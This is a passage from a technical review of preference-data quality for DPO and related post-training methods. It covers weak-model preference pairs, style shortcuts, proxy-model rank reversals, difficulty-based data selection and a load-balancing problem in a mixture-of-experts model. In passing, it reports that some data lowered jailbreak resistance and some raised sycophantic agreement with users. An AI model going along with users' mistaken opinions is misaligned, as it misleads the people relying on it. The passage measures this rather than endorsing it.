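Whether DPO can produce responses much better than the chosen ones depends on where the rejected ones come from. But the paper with this formula concludes that one shouldn't expect DPO to do so. That is right for the example it gives, in which the reference model writes the rejected responses. Then $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and $\pi_r$ cancel when $\beta$ is 1, and the policy copies the chosen responses exactly.

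Something similar happens if the policy keeps writing new rejected responses as it trains. Raising the probability of some of its own responses must lower that of others, so the average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ over them is zero. Near the start of training, the rejected half of DPO's gradient therefore averages to about zero, and DPO mostly imitates the chosen responses. In experiments, this form of DPO scored close to plain SFT on the same chosen responses. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended answers, DPO scored 37.6 and SFT scored 35.8 with UltraFeedback prompts. With prompts from the Open Assistant 2 dataset, they scored 19.0 and 18.7.

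### An 8B model trained on the answers of a 3B model

To test weak data at a realistic scale, Geng and colleagues started with the 8-billion-parameter SFT model from Tülu 3. The responses in Tülu 3's original preference pairs came from many models, some with 70 billion parameters or more, and were scored by GPT-4o. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but had one small model write every chosen response and a still smaller model from the same family write every rejected one, without using a judge. All scores are averages over the same eleven benchmarks.

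| Preference data | Generator of chosen responses | Generator of rejected responses | 8B model after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 34.3 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 38.7 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 45.8 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | many models | many models | 63.0 |

The best weak dataset beat the original by 0.4 points, but this lead means little because Geng and colleagues kept the best of five random seeds, as the Tülu 3 team had done. Even a tie is remarkable, given that GPT-4o rated the weak dataset's chosen responses 3.98 out of 5 on average and the original's 4.44.

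However, Qwen 2.5 3B was weak only on average. It scored 63.1 on a set of difficult mathematics problems, compared with 31.2 for the model being trained, and it also scored higher on AlpacaEval 2 and TruthfulQA. These three benchmarks account for about two thirds of the 6.2-point gain, so some of the improvement may be ordinary learning from a better source.

The 1.5B generator provides cleaner evidence. It scored lower than the model in training on nine of the eleven benchmarks, yet DPO on its responses improved the model's scores on eight of those nine. Accuracy on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, rose from 76.0% to 79.8%, although the generator scored only 66.2%. The average gain was just 2.1 points, but learning from a better model can't explain most of it.

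The researchers then built 21 datasets, one for each pair of seven Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Performance rose with the average quality gap between chosen and rejected responses, then levelled off once the gap reached about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale. The original Tülu 3 data fell on the same curve. Raising the quality of the chosen responses also helped, until the model generating them was roughly as strong as the model being trained.

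Two of the 21 datasets made the model worse than it had been after SFT. In both, the 72B model wrote the chosen responses and the 32B or 14B model wrote the rejected ones. Training lowered the probability of both kinds of response. Geng and colleagues suspect that this did harm because even the rejected responses were much better than the policy's own, so DPO was suppressing good behaviour.

The recipe also worked with other labels, another SFT model and another algorithm. GPT-4o preferred the larger model's response in 80.5% of pairs, and training on its labels instead gave a score of 62.9. OLMo 2 7B rose from 50.0 to 55.0 with the weak pairs and to 54.8 with its own original preference data. With SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model, the Tülu 3 SFT model scored 62.4, one point less than with DPO.

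### Holding the gap fixed

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* is a useful comparison because it started from the same 8B SFT model. It used a large reward model to score several responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, then built two kinds of datasets. In one, the chosen responses improved while the gap between chosen and rejected scores stayed about the same. In the other, the gap widened while the chosen responses stayed the same. The effects were largest on AlpacaEval 2.

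| What changed | Average score of chosen responses | Average gap | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better chosen responses, large gap | −5.15 → −2.98 | about 3.5 | 24.3 → 33.0 |
| Better chosen responses, small gap | −6.59 → −3.56 | about 1.4 | 21.3 → 28.4 |
| Wider gap only | −2.98 | 1.92 → 3.54 | 31.6 → 33.0 |
| Wider gap only | −3.56 | 1.34 → 4.51 | 28.4 → 29.2 |

One extra reward point in the chosen responses raised the benchmark score by 2.3 to 4.0 points, while one extra point in the gap between chosen and rejected responses raised it by less than 0.9. The effect of chosen quality was much smaller on three other benchmarks, which cover knowledge, instruction following and school mathematics, but it still averaged about 2 points, more than the effect of the gap. Each result is an average of three runs.

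These findings contradict the idea that only the gap matters, but Geng and colleagues don't claim that. They also found that widening the gap stops helping beyond a certain point, and the gaps in the table may all be past that point. Both papers also report that weak pairs can be useful. Training on the worst dataset in the table raised the SFT model's AlpacaEval 2 score from 12.7 to 21.3, though it lowered its IFEval score from 74.3 to 72.3.

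They seem to disagree about how soon better chosen responses stop helping. Geng and colleagues saw little benefit once the chosen responses matched the level of the model being trained, whereas AlpacaEval 2 scores kept rising here. The results don't conflict if the poorer chosen responses here were below the level of the SFT model, but we can't tell from the reward scores in the table. The choice of benchmark also matters. Across Geng and colleagues' three weak datasets, AlpacaEval 2 scores ranged from 15.8 to 36.1, while the overall average ranged only from 59.3 to 63.4.

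Good chosen responses also made other improvements to the data more effective. Replacing 10% of the data with pairs whose rejected responses came from the policy raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 4.9 points if the chosen responses were good and by 1.9 if they were mediocre.

Ivison and colleagues found that generator strength made little difference within UltraFeedback. This result is compatible with both papers and so doesn't favor the delta hypothesis, because none of their three subsets improved the SFT model by more than 1.3 points, which left little room for differences in chosen quality to show.

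### When one model writes every chosen response

Curci and colleagues point to a different weakness in Geng and colleagues' recipe. If one model writes all the chosen responses and another writes all the rejected ones, any consistent difference between the two models' responses also predicts the label.

Take a feature of style that has nothing to do with quality, such as bold text. The larger model uses it in a share $p_c$ of its responses and the smaller one in a share $p_r$, independently of each other. Now guess that the response with the feature is the chosen one, and toss a coin if both or neither have it. The probability of guessing correctly is

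$$p_c(1-p_r)+\tfrac12\big[p_c\,p_r+(1-p_c)(1-p_r)\big]=\tfrac12+\tfrac12(p_c-p_r)$$

If the smaller model uses the feature more often, the opposite guess works equally well, so the accuracy is $\tfrac12+\tfrac12|p_c-p_r|$. With $p_c=0.8$ and $p_r=0.3$, only the chosen response has the feature in 56% of pairs. The two responses are alike in another 38%, and guessing by coin flip is right in half of those. The total accuracy is therefore 75%, even though the feature carries no information about quality.

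DPO's optimal policy can use such a feature more often than the larger model does. If the reference model uses bold text half the time and $\beta$ is 1, for example, the formula for $\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}$ gives a policy that uses it 90% of the time. The experiment with bold headings showed the same kind of overshoot, but there it was intentional.

Adding pairs from the same two models doesn't help, because each model still uses the feature at the same rate. An average over the whole dataset can also hide the problem. For example, the larger model might use a feature in 80% of its mathematics responses and 30% of its programming responses, while the smaller model does the reverse. If the prompts are split evenly between the two subjects, the feature doesn't predict the label overall, but within each subject it still predicts the label 75% of the time. With many generators, a model that often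 uses bold text sometimes writes the chosen response and sometimes the rejected one, so the shortcut weakens. It disappears only if style doesn't affect the judge's choices and is unrelated to quality.

To test this, Curci and colleagues kept the prompts from OLMo 2 1B's preference dataset and had five pairs of models write new responses. The original dataset has responses from many models, ranked by a language-model judge. These are the changes in OLMo2-1B-SFT's average over four benchmarks, starting from 38.75.

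| Preference data | Change in average |
|---|---|
| Original: many models and a judge | +4.80 |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | +0.67 |
| Qwen3 4B over 0.6B | +0.46 |
| OLMo 2 32B over 1B | −0.44 |
| Gemma 2 27B over 9B | −0.53 |
| OLMo 2 7B over 1B | −0.88 |
| Average of the five pairs | −0.14 |

These datasets show evidence of shortcuts. The chosen response was the longer one in about 82% of the Qwen3 pairs and 87% of the Gemma 2 pairs, but in only 55% of the original pairs. Length can't be the whole explanation, since the OLMo 2 pairs did worst and had no such bias. A simple classifier given only eleven formatting features of answers to GSM8K problems could also tell chosen from rejected responses perfectly for one pair of models and fairly well for an OLMo 2 pair (areas under the ROC curve of 1.00 and 0.83, where 0.5 is chance).

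The policies also learned to rank the single-pair data about 27 percentage points more accurately than the original data, without a matching improvement on benchmarks. Curci and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the policies exploited style. But a larger difference in real quality would also make the pairs easier to rank, so the higher accuracy doesn't prove that the policies exploited style.

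They then tried more generators without a judge. In one version, they mixed largely the same models as before. In another, they sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark scores and always treated the response from the higher tier as the chosen one. The changes below are averages over seven benchmarks.

| Model in training | Original data | Average single pair | Same models, mixed | Nine models in tiers |
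|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +3.18 | +0.55 | +0.79 | +1.45 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +3.83 | +0.82 | +1.21 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.11 | +0.54 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.49 | +0.06 |

Mixing the same models isolates the effect of variety better, and it gained at most 0.4 points over the average single pair. Using nine models helped more in three cases, but it also changed the generators' strength and the size of the gaps between them. Most of the original data's advantage remains unexplained. It may come from the judge, which can pick the usually weaker model's answer when that answer is better.

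### Why the same recipe worked for one group and not the other

Geng and colleagues' weak pairs raised OLMo 2 7B by an average of 6.1 points on the four benchmarks that Curci and colleagues used, or close equivalents, so the choice of benchmarks doesn't explain the disagreement. Selection may explain some of it, though picking a lucky seed is unlikely to produce 6 points. Geng and colleagues kept the best of several seeds for their main result, while Curci and colleagues did not, and chose their training settings on separate benchmarks.

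The training settings are another possible explanation. Curci and colleagues found that learning rates that suited the original data often did serious damage with single-pair data, so they also tried lower ones. Geng and colleagues had also used low rates, so this isn't a clear difference between the two studies.

The generators differ more obviously. Curci and colleagues did not test chosen responses from Qwen 2.5 3B against rejected ones from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the pair that worked best for Geng and colleagues. In that pair, the chosen responses averaged 709 tokens and the rejected ones 776, so a policy couldn't have gained by simply writing more. Geng and colleagues think the small models sometimes repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. DPO may have taught the policy to avoid this. Curci and colleagues discarded responses that hit the length limit, which would have removed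 many such examples.

The strength of the rejected responses may also matter. On GSM8K, OLMo2-1B-SFT solves 52% of the problems, the finished OLMo 2 1B solves 67%, and Gemma 2 9B solves 80%. In three of the five pairs, the rejected responses came from a model that was better at mathematics than the policy, and those are the three that lowered the policy's average. This resembles Geng and colleagues' failures with the 72B model. The pattern doesn't hold for every policy, because Qwen2 1.5B is also weaker than the finished OLMo 2 1B on GSM8K, yet it gained most (1.32 points) from the pair with OLMo 2 32B's responses as chosen and OLMo 2 1B's as rejected.

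The most informative missing experiment would be to train OLMo2-1B-SFT on preference pairs with chosen responses from Qwen 2.5 3B and rejected responses from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The likely explanation would be the choice of generators if the model improved by several points, and the model's size or training history if it didn't.

### A gap can be right for quality and wrong for something else

The *Olmo 3* team used both kinds of data. For its reasoning model, it relied on pairs in which Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen response and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected one. It left the rejected responses unfiltered, since a wrong answer might provide a useful contrast. For the ordinary assistant, it added pairs that a language-model judge had ranked, with responses from a more varied set of models, and it reports that the two kinds of data brought complementary gains. One possible reason, based on Curci and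 colleagues' theory, is that a habit that identifies Qwen3 32B predicts the label less well once other models write some of the chosen responses.

The same data can still have a different effect on another model. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes DPO on the Olmo 3 reasoning pairs with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. Training converged, but the model's accuracy fell below that of the SFT checkpoint. The developers saw no such drop in a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token. After they switched off the mechanisms that spread tokens evenly across subnetworks, DPO improved the responses and preserved the model's reasoning. The problem was in the training setup, but someone comparing only benchmark scores could have blamed the data.

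For reasoning, *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) concludes that the correctness of the final answer doesn't explain why such pairs work. The researchers rated several aspects of the reasoning and trained on the pairs with the largest gap in each. As few as 1,000 pairs improved the model, and further pairs added less and less. Coherence between steps was the most reliable criterion for choosing pairs. "Better" can thus refer to several differences at once, and not all of them have to favour the larger model.

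Safety is an example. Qwen 2.5 3B scores 57.6 on resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, while Qwen 2.5 1.5B scores 71.1. When Geng and colleagues trained the Tülu 3 SFT model to prefer the 3B model's responses, the SFT model's score fell from 90.1 to 74.7. Training on the original Tülu 3 pairs also lowered it, to 79.1, so the prompts are probably part of the cause. But the responses that produced the highest average on ordinary benchmarks also produced the lowest resistance to jailbreaks.

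Blank and colleagues found in August 2026 that some types of Olmo 3 preference data do more than others to raise sycophantic agreement, a model's tendency to go along with a user's mistaken opinion. A developer who compared these data types only on mathematics and coding would miss that difference.

### What PPO might do with weak pairs

Geng and colleagues, Curci and colleagues, and *What Matters in Data for DPO?* did not test PPO. Geng and colleagues tried one alternative to DPO, SimPO, but it also trains directly on stored pairs. The closest evidence is Morimura and colleagues' small experiment, in which mixed-quality data hurt DPO but not PPO. That experiment didn't separate the quality of the chosen responses from the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses.

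In principle, PPO should depend even less on good chosen responses, because it would use the 3B and 1.5B models' answers only to fit a reward model. That reward model would have to score answers from an 8B policy, many of them better than anything in its training data. If the reward model had learned to recognize correct reasoning, PPO could make the policy much better than both small models.

The reward model used in PPO has a loss of the same form as DPO's and is open to the same shortcuts, so using PPO wouldn't remove the problem that Curci and colleagues describe. If the reward model had learned to recognize the 3B model's formatting, PPO would train the policy to produce that formatting. PPO could even make the problem worse, because the policy would keep generating new text and being trained toward higher scores.

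A direct comparison would be to train one reward model on the weak Qwen 2.5 pairs and another on the original Tülu 3 pairs, then run PPO with each, using the same SFT model and prompts. With DPO, the models trained on the two datasets scored 0.4 points apart. A much larger difference with PPO, in either direction, would show that the value of good chosen responses depends on the algorithm.

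## Do findings about data from small models hold for larger ones?

Most of the experiments described so far used policies with at most 13 billion parameters, and some used fewer than one billion. Developers often compare datasets on a small model, called a proxy model, because training it costs much less than training a large one. This method works unless the datasets rank in a different order on the larger model, which is called a rank reversal.

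The strongest evidence that proxies work comes from pretraining, the stage that produces the base model.

### Evidence from pretraining

Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained language models of several sizes on ten collections of text and compared their losses on six test sets. Six of the collections came from single sources, such as Wikipedia, and automatic selection methods produced the other four. Collections that gave a 57-million-parameter model a low loss generally did the same for a 760-million-parameter model, even though the larger model took 175 times as much compute to train. It had about 13 times as many parameters and trained on proportionally more text.

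With 40-million-parameter proxies, which used 370 times less compute, the match stayed close on four test sets but was weaker on the question-answering sets SQuAD and TriviaQA.

Small models were informative even about tasks they couldn't do. On HellaSwag, where a model must choose the most plausible continuation of a text, some small models did no better than guessing, but their losses still rose and fell with the large model's as the training data changed. Loss reflects small changes in the probability of the right answer, while accuracy changes only when the model picks a different answer. Comparisons of preference data mostly use accuracy or win rates, which are less sensitive to such small changes.

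It is also easier to rank ten very different collections than several similar ones. When Khaddaj and colleagues used proxies for the finer task of selecting training text for the 760-million-parameter model, the selected text was always better than a random sample. But the benefit began to shrink once the proxy used only a quarter of the large model's compute.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared 23 datasets in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* Some of the datasets differed only in how strictly they had been filtered or stripped of repeated text. At a standard learning rate, the ranking from a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 model differed greatly from the ranking from a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. They had tuned the larger model's settings separately for each dataset, as a developer would before an expensive run. When they trained the small model with a learning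 rate at least 30 times lower, the correlation between the two rankings rose above 0.95.

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the model's weights, and a single step shows why it can change the ranking. Let $\eta$ be the learning rate, $g$ the gradient of the training loss, $g_{\mathrm{val}}$ the gradient of the loss on a separate validation set, and $H$ the matrix that describes how the validation loss curves. The validation loss then changes by approximately

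$$\Delta\ell_{\mathrm{val}}\approx-\eta\,g_{\mathrm{val}}^{\top}g+\frac{\eta^{2}}{2}\,g^{\top}Hg$$

The negative term is the benefit of moving in a useful direction, and the positive term is the harm from overshooting, which grows with the square of the learning rate. As an invented example, suppose dataset A has $g_{\mathrm{val}}^{\top}g=1$ and $g^{\top}Hg=10$, while dataset B has 0.8 and 4 for the same quantities.

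| Learning rate | Change in loss with A | Change in loss with B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.0095 | −0.0078 |
| 0.1 | −0.05 | −0.06 |
| 0.2 | 0 | −0.08 |

Dataset A is better at the lowest learning rate and B at the other two. Wang and colleagues observed this kind of reversal in a 125-million-parameter model. DCLM, a large web corpus, gave better results than a version of it with less repeated text at one learning rate but worse results at a slightly higher one.

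But the formula doesn't explain why a very low rate should pick the right dataset. In the example, a very low rate picks A, even though B is better when each dataset is trained at its own best rate (0.1 for A and 0.2 for B). Wang and colleagues found in experiments that very low rates usually rank datasets in the same order as full tuning, but they proved this only for very wide random-feature models, a much simpler kind of network.

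Neither study tested preference data, so applying their results to DPO or PPO is an inference. The learning-rate problem probably applies to them too, because the formula holds for any smooth loss and Curci and colleagues encountered the problem with their single-pair data.

This consistency across model sizes is less certain to hold for preference data, because some properties of the data depend on the policy, such as whether the responses are on-policy. The same explanation of why bread rises may also be better than anything a 1-billion-parameter model would write but worse than a 70-billion-parameter model's usual answer. Validation loss is also less useful for preference data, because a policy can reach a low DPO loss without writing better answers.

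A finding about preference data from small models may not hold for larger ones because the models differ in capacity, because of the training settings, or because of the way a benchmark scores answers. A developer can correct for poor settings and unreliable scoring, but a difference in capacity limits what results from any small model can show about a larger one.

### Preference pairs that are too hard for a small model

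Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* that a correctly labeled pair can still harm a model that lacks the capacity to learn from it. To measure each pair's difficulty, they split a dataset in half at random, trained a model on each half with DPO, and computed each model's DPO loss on the other half. They did this for three different splits and averaged each pair's losses. A high average means that models trained on other pairs fail to predict this pair's label.

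The order in which models learned to rank the same test pairs correctly was similar across models from three families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. A pair's difficulty therefore depends partly on the pair itself and not only on the model.

The researchers then trained on only the easiest half of UltraFeedback. The results depend heavily on the benchmark.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, all pairs | AlpacaEval 2, easiest half | GSM8K, all pairs | GSM8K, easiest half |
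|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 12.5 | 28.9 | 30.4 | 14.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.5 | 25.3 | 54.8 | 48.8 |

Leaving out the difficult pairs greatly improved win rates on open-ended questions but lowered school mathematics scores. GSM8K accuracy also fell slightly for Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Gao, Li and colleagues note that mathematics problems are often among the difficult pairs. They also found that Mistral often gave correct answers in a conversational style that didn't count as correct on the benchmark, so format explains part of its loss. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% brought Mistral's score back to 28.6. The difficult pairs were evidently of some use, even for models of this size.

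To test the role of capacity, the researchers trained Qwen 2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on a dataset of about 7,000 pairs, ordered from easy to difficult. They fitted a parabola to each model's win rates and took its peak as the best share of the data to use. The best share was 64% for the 3B model and 81% for the 14B model. A developer who used the 3B model to choose the cutoff for the 14B model would therefore discard 36% of the pairs instead of 19%.

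The direction of this result is plausible, but the two percentages are uncertain. A parabola is nearly flat around its peak, so small errors in the win rates can shift the estimated peak a long way. Because the pairs came in order of difficulty, using more of them could also mean taking more training steps, and longer training may harm a larger model less for reasons unrelated to difficulty. However, changing the learning rate for Mistral 7B neither prevented nor delayed the decline on difficult pairs, which is some evidence against this explanation.

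Wrong labels are another possible explanation for the harm. Gao, Li and colleagues flipped the labels of the most difficult 40% of pairs and saw no improvement, but this is a weak test, because if 30% of those labels were wrong, flipping them all would leave 70% wrong. They also flipped only the labels that conflicted with a strong reward model's scores. This raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rates of the two models in the table by just 0.6 and 0.4 points, which is better evidence that mislabelling isn't the main cause. Mislabelling may still contribute, because difficult pairs did more harm in UltraFeedback, which contains known labelling errors, than in the cleaner 7,000-pair dataset.

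A small model can still help identify the difficult pairs. When the researchers ordered the data for a 7B model by difficulty as measured with 3B models, the 7B model did only slightly worse than with its own ordering. So the order of difficulty seems to carry over to larger models better than the cutoff does.

### Long solutions and short ones

In an experiment with SFT instead of preference training, the ranking of the datasets fully reversed between small and large models. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, trained ten models on solutions to the same 7,500 mathematics problems. One comparison was between long solutions, with a lot of reflection on earlier steps, and short, direct ones. Another was between solutions from a 72-billion-parameter model and solutions from a 3-billion-parameter model. The table gives the differences in average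 score over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model in training | Long minus short solutions | 72B minus 3B source |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | −4.7 | −3.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | −7.1 | −0.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | −3.1 | +0.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +1.7 | +6.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | +4.9 | +3.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | +13.7 | +6.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −3.7 | −1.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6 | +1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +3.7 | +0.5 |
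| Llama 3.3 70B | +3.8 | +4.3 |

In both model families, short solutions were better for models with up to 3 billion parameters, and long ones were better for models with 7 billion or more. Between the 1.5B and 32B Qwen models, the difference in performance between the two datasets shifted in favor of long solutions by almost 21 points, which is far too much to be noise. Someone who compared the datasets using a 1.5B model would have chosen the wrong one for a 32B model.

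The evidence about the source of the solutions is weaker for mid-sized models. One of the five benchmarks has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises the average by about 0.7 points, which is larger than some of the differences in the table.

Training settings can't easily explain the reversal for long solutions. The largest models were trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a small number of new weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. But long solutions already had the advantage in the 7B and 8B models, where all the weights were trained, as in the smaller models.

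Capacity depends on more than the number of parameters, however. A 1.5B Qwen model specialized in mathematics had a much smaller disadvantage with long solutions than the general 1.5B model. Li, Yue and colleagues suggest that small models struggle partly because they know less about the subject.

Small models could also learn from long solutions when these made up a small share of the training data. With one long solution for every four short ones, Qwen 2.5 3B scored 45.9, compared with 43.4 for short solutions alone and 40.3 for long ones alone. A developer who compared only the two unmixed datasets would have discarded long solutions that could help even the small model.

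Results might not reverse at the same model sizes under DPO, because DPO doesn't simply imitate the chosen response. In Geng and colleagues' experiments, the same weak responses made models worse under SFT and better under DPO. So chosen responses that are too complex for a small model to imitate may still form useful pairs with much worse rejected ones.

### Does SimPO really go from worst to best?

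An algorithm's rank may also depend on model size. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B and 7B parameters on GSM8K problems. SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model, scored lowest of the offline methods at every size up to 3B and highest at 7B. Li concludes that model size caused this reversal.

Strict and flexible matching of GSM8K answers lead to very different conclusions. Strict matching accepts only answers in a prescribed format, while flexible matching accepts the right number in any format.

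| Training | Strict, 1.5B | Strict, 3B | Strict, 7B | Flexible, 1.5B | Flexible, 3B | Flexible, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 | – | 62.9 | – |
| SFT | 54.7 | 18.0 | 76.4 | 55.6 | 44.3 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 51.2 | 16.5 | 83.9 | 49.8 | 42.9 | 85.0 |
| SimPO | 43.4 | 6.9 | 85.8 | 43.1 | 40.6 | 81.0 |

Before this training, the 3B model found the right number for 62.9% of the problems but wrote it in the required format for only 10.7%. SFT and DPO raised its score under strict matching, which requires that format. But all three methods lowered its score by 19 to 22 points under flexible matching, which also accepts other formats. The 3B scores therefore mostly reflect how well each method taught the format.

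At 7B, SimPO ranks first of five methods by strict matching but fourth by flexible matching, behind DPO and two related methods, IPO and KTO. It ranked fifth by flexible matching at 1.5B, so its rise of one place is too small to call a reversal.

SimPO's strict score at 7B may be higher than its flexible score because the model keeps writing after it has answered. Flexible matching usually takes the last number in a response, so a correct answer followed by another number can pass the strict test and fail the flexible one. Li interprets the higher strict score as a sign of exceptionally good formatting, but better formatting alone would bring the two scores closer together without raising the strict score above the flexible one.

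The reversal between SFT and DPO holds up better. By flexible matching, SFT leads by 5.8 points at 1.5B, and DPO leads by 4.7 at 7B. SFT used GSM8K's reference solutions, which may have been better than what the 1.5B model could write but no better than the 7B model's own. That would fit the other evidence that a policy's ability affects how useful good responses are.

Even this reversal could be due to something other than size, because several conditions changed at 7B. The 7B models were trained only with LoRA, while the main runs at smaller sizes updated all the weights. Li also trained the 3B model with LoRA and got nearly the same strict scores as with full training, which suggests that LoRA isn't responsible. But without a full training run at 7B, we can't tell whether LoRA affects the larger model differently. It is also surprising that the 3B scores with LoRA match those from the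 original full training runs to two decimals for both SFT (18.04) and SimPO (6.90), since LoRA and full training are different methods.

The training times are also hard to explain. SFT and SimPO took about 12 minutes at 3B and about 330 minutes at 7B on one GPU of the same type. A model with little more than twice as many parameters shouldn't normally take 27 times as long to train. The 7B runs may have included more training steps, or a technical bottleneck may have slowed them without affecting the result.

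The 7B runs provide less evidence than their number suggests, because a software bug made runs with different random seeds process the data in the same order, usually with identical results. After Li fixed the bug, SimPO's average at 1.5B fell from 43.4 to 38.7, and two DPO runs at 3B differed by 4 points. The paper reports no corrected runs at 7B, where SimPO's strict lead over DPO is only 2 points. With 1,319 test questions, the choice of questions alone gives each method's score a standard error of about 1 point.

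SimPO's settings may have put it at a disadvantage in small models. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)-\gamma\right)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response and $\gamma$ is a target for the margin between the two responses. Li used $\beta=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.5$. With these values, the margin reaches its target only when the average log-probability per token is 5 higher for the chosen response, which makes its typical token about 150 times as probable. Gao, Li and colleagues followed the recommendations of SimPO's developers and used $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=1.6$. The required difference is then only 0.8, or about 2.2 times as probable.

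This affects how quickly SimPO's push on a pair of responses weakens as the model learns to distinguish them. The push is proportional to $\sigma(\gamma-\beta\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in average log-probability between the preferred and rejected responses. Once $\Delta$ has risen from 0 to 2, the push has fallen to 10% of its initial strength with the recommended settings, but only to 92% with Li's. With Li's settings, SimPO would therefore keep pushing apart responses that the model already distinguishes very clearly. That could damage a small model, but confirming it would require a run with other settings. With the recommended settings and UltraFeedback data, Gao, Li and colleagues' Qwen 2.5 7B scored 85.2 on GSM8K after SimPO and 82.8 after DPO, but their Llama 3 8B scored 7 points lower with SimPO than with DPO. So which method scores higher can change between models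 of almost the same size.

The preference pairs may have changed with model size too. They came from what Li calls model self-play on the training problems, but the paper doesn't identify which model generated them. If each model generated its own pairs, the larger models probably learned from better responses. If one model generated them all, the pairs were on-policy for that model and off-policy for the others. Either way, some aspect of data quality changed with size.

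The gaps between algorithms also depend on the benchmark. At 1.5B parameters, scores after SFT, DPO, SimPO, KTO and SGRPO, an online reinforcement-learning method, span 19.3 points on GSM8K but only 0.54 points on the harder MATH benchmark. SimPO comes second on MATH, but the differences are too small to support a ranking. Li's experiments show that an algorithm's rank on a benchmark at one model size may not predict its rank at another, but they don't show that size causes the change.

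Model size may have had a more interesting effect on SGRPO. On GSM8K, SGRPO scored 1.5 points below DPO at 0.5B but 8.9 points above it at 1.5B. Li suggests that the 1.5B model solved enough problems by itself to learn from its successes. This would be a real effect of capacity, because a model that almost never finds a correct answer can learn little from a program that checks its attempts. In the tests, however, the 1.5B model saw eight worked examples before each question, while the 0.5B model saw none. Li didn't test SGRPO at 3B or 7B.

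### When the data get the blame for a training setting

Instella-MoE's accuracy dropped after DPO on the Olmo 3 reasoning pairs, and the developers traced the drop to a setting that dense models don't have. The model has 16 billion parameters but uses 2.8 billion for each token. In each of 26 layers, a router sends the token to 6 of 64 subnetworks, called experts.

Mixture-of-experts models need a way to stop the router from sending most tokens to a few experts. Instella-MoE gives each expert an adjustable bias that makes the router more or less likely to choose it. After every training step, the bias goes down for overused experts and up for underused ones, at a rate of 0.001. An extra loss term also encourages an even spread of tokens.

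Updating the biases at this rate worked in earlier stages, when the model's other weights were also changing quickly. The DPO stage used a peak learning rate of 0.00000008, which is 1,250 times lower than in SFT, but the biases were still updated at the same rate. Over the roughly 440 steps of DPO training, a bias could shift by as much as 0.44 while the other weights barely changed. Tokens could then be sent to experts that had not learned to process them.

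Measurements in the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* support this explanation. The report compares two DPO runs that used the same preference pairs and differed only in whether load balancing was on. The router's top choice of expert differed from the SFT model's for 54% of tokens with load balancing on, but for only 5% with it off. Neither the data nor the model's capacity can explain this difference, since both were the same in the two runs.

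With load balancing off, the pairs had some of the same effects on Instella-MoE as on the dense 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. The table gives the change in score from the SFT model to the DPO model.

| Benchmark | Instella-MoE | Olmo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Average of twelve benchmarks | +1.1 | +0.5 |
| IFEval (instruction following) | −4.4 | −4.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | +4.7 | +2.9 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | +1.9 | +2.2 |
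| AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended answers) | +5.9 | −1.5 |

The two models differed in architecture, SFT data and training settings, so exact agreement would be surprising. A developer who first tried the pairs on the dense model would still have correctly expected a higher LiveCodeBench score and worse instruction following in Instella-MoE. The dense model's results would have been poor predictors for AlpacaEval 2 and for BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks on which the dense model lost 2.7 points and Instella-MoE gained 0.4. On HumanEval+, another programming benchmark, the dense model gained 1.8 points while Instella-MoE's score hardly changed.

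## Why has no single measure of data quality settled the question?

A developer can score every preference pair and train only on the best ones, instead of comparing whole datasets. Researchers have proposed several measures for this, but they often give the same pair conflicting ratings. Some favour pairs whose responses differ a lot, while others favour pairs whose responses are hard to tell apart. Nearly all the tests of these measures used DPO or a closely related algorithm, so they can't show whether a pair that is good for DPO is also good for PPO.

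### How the measures score a pair

The external margin is the difference between the scores that a separate reward model $R$ gives the two responses:

$$M_R=|R(x,y_c)-R(x,y_r)|$$

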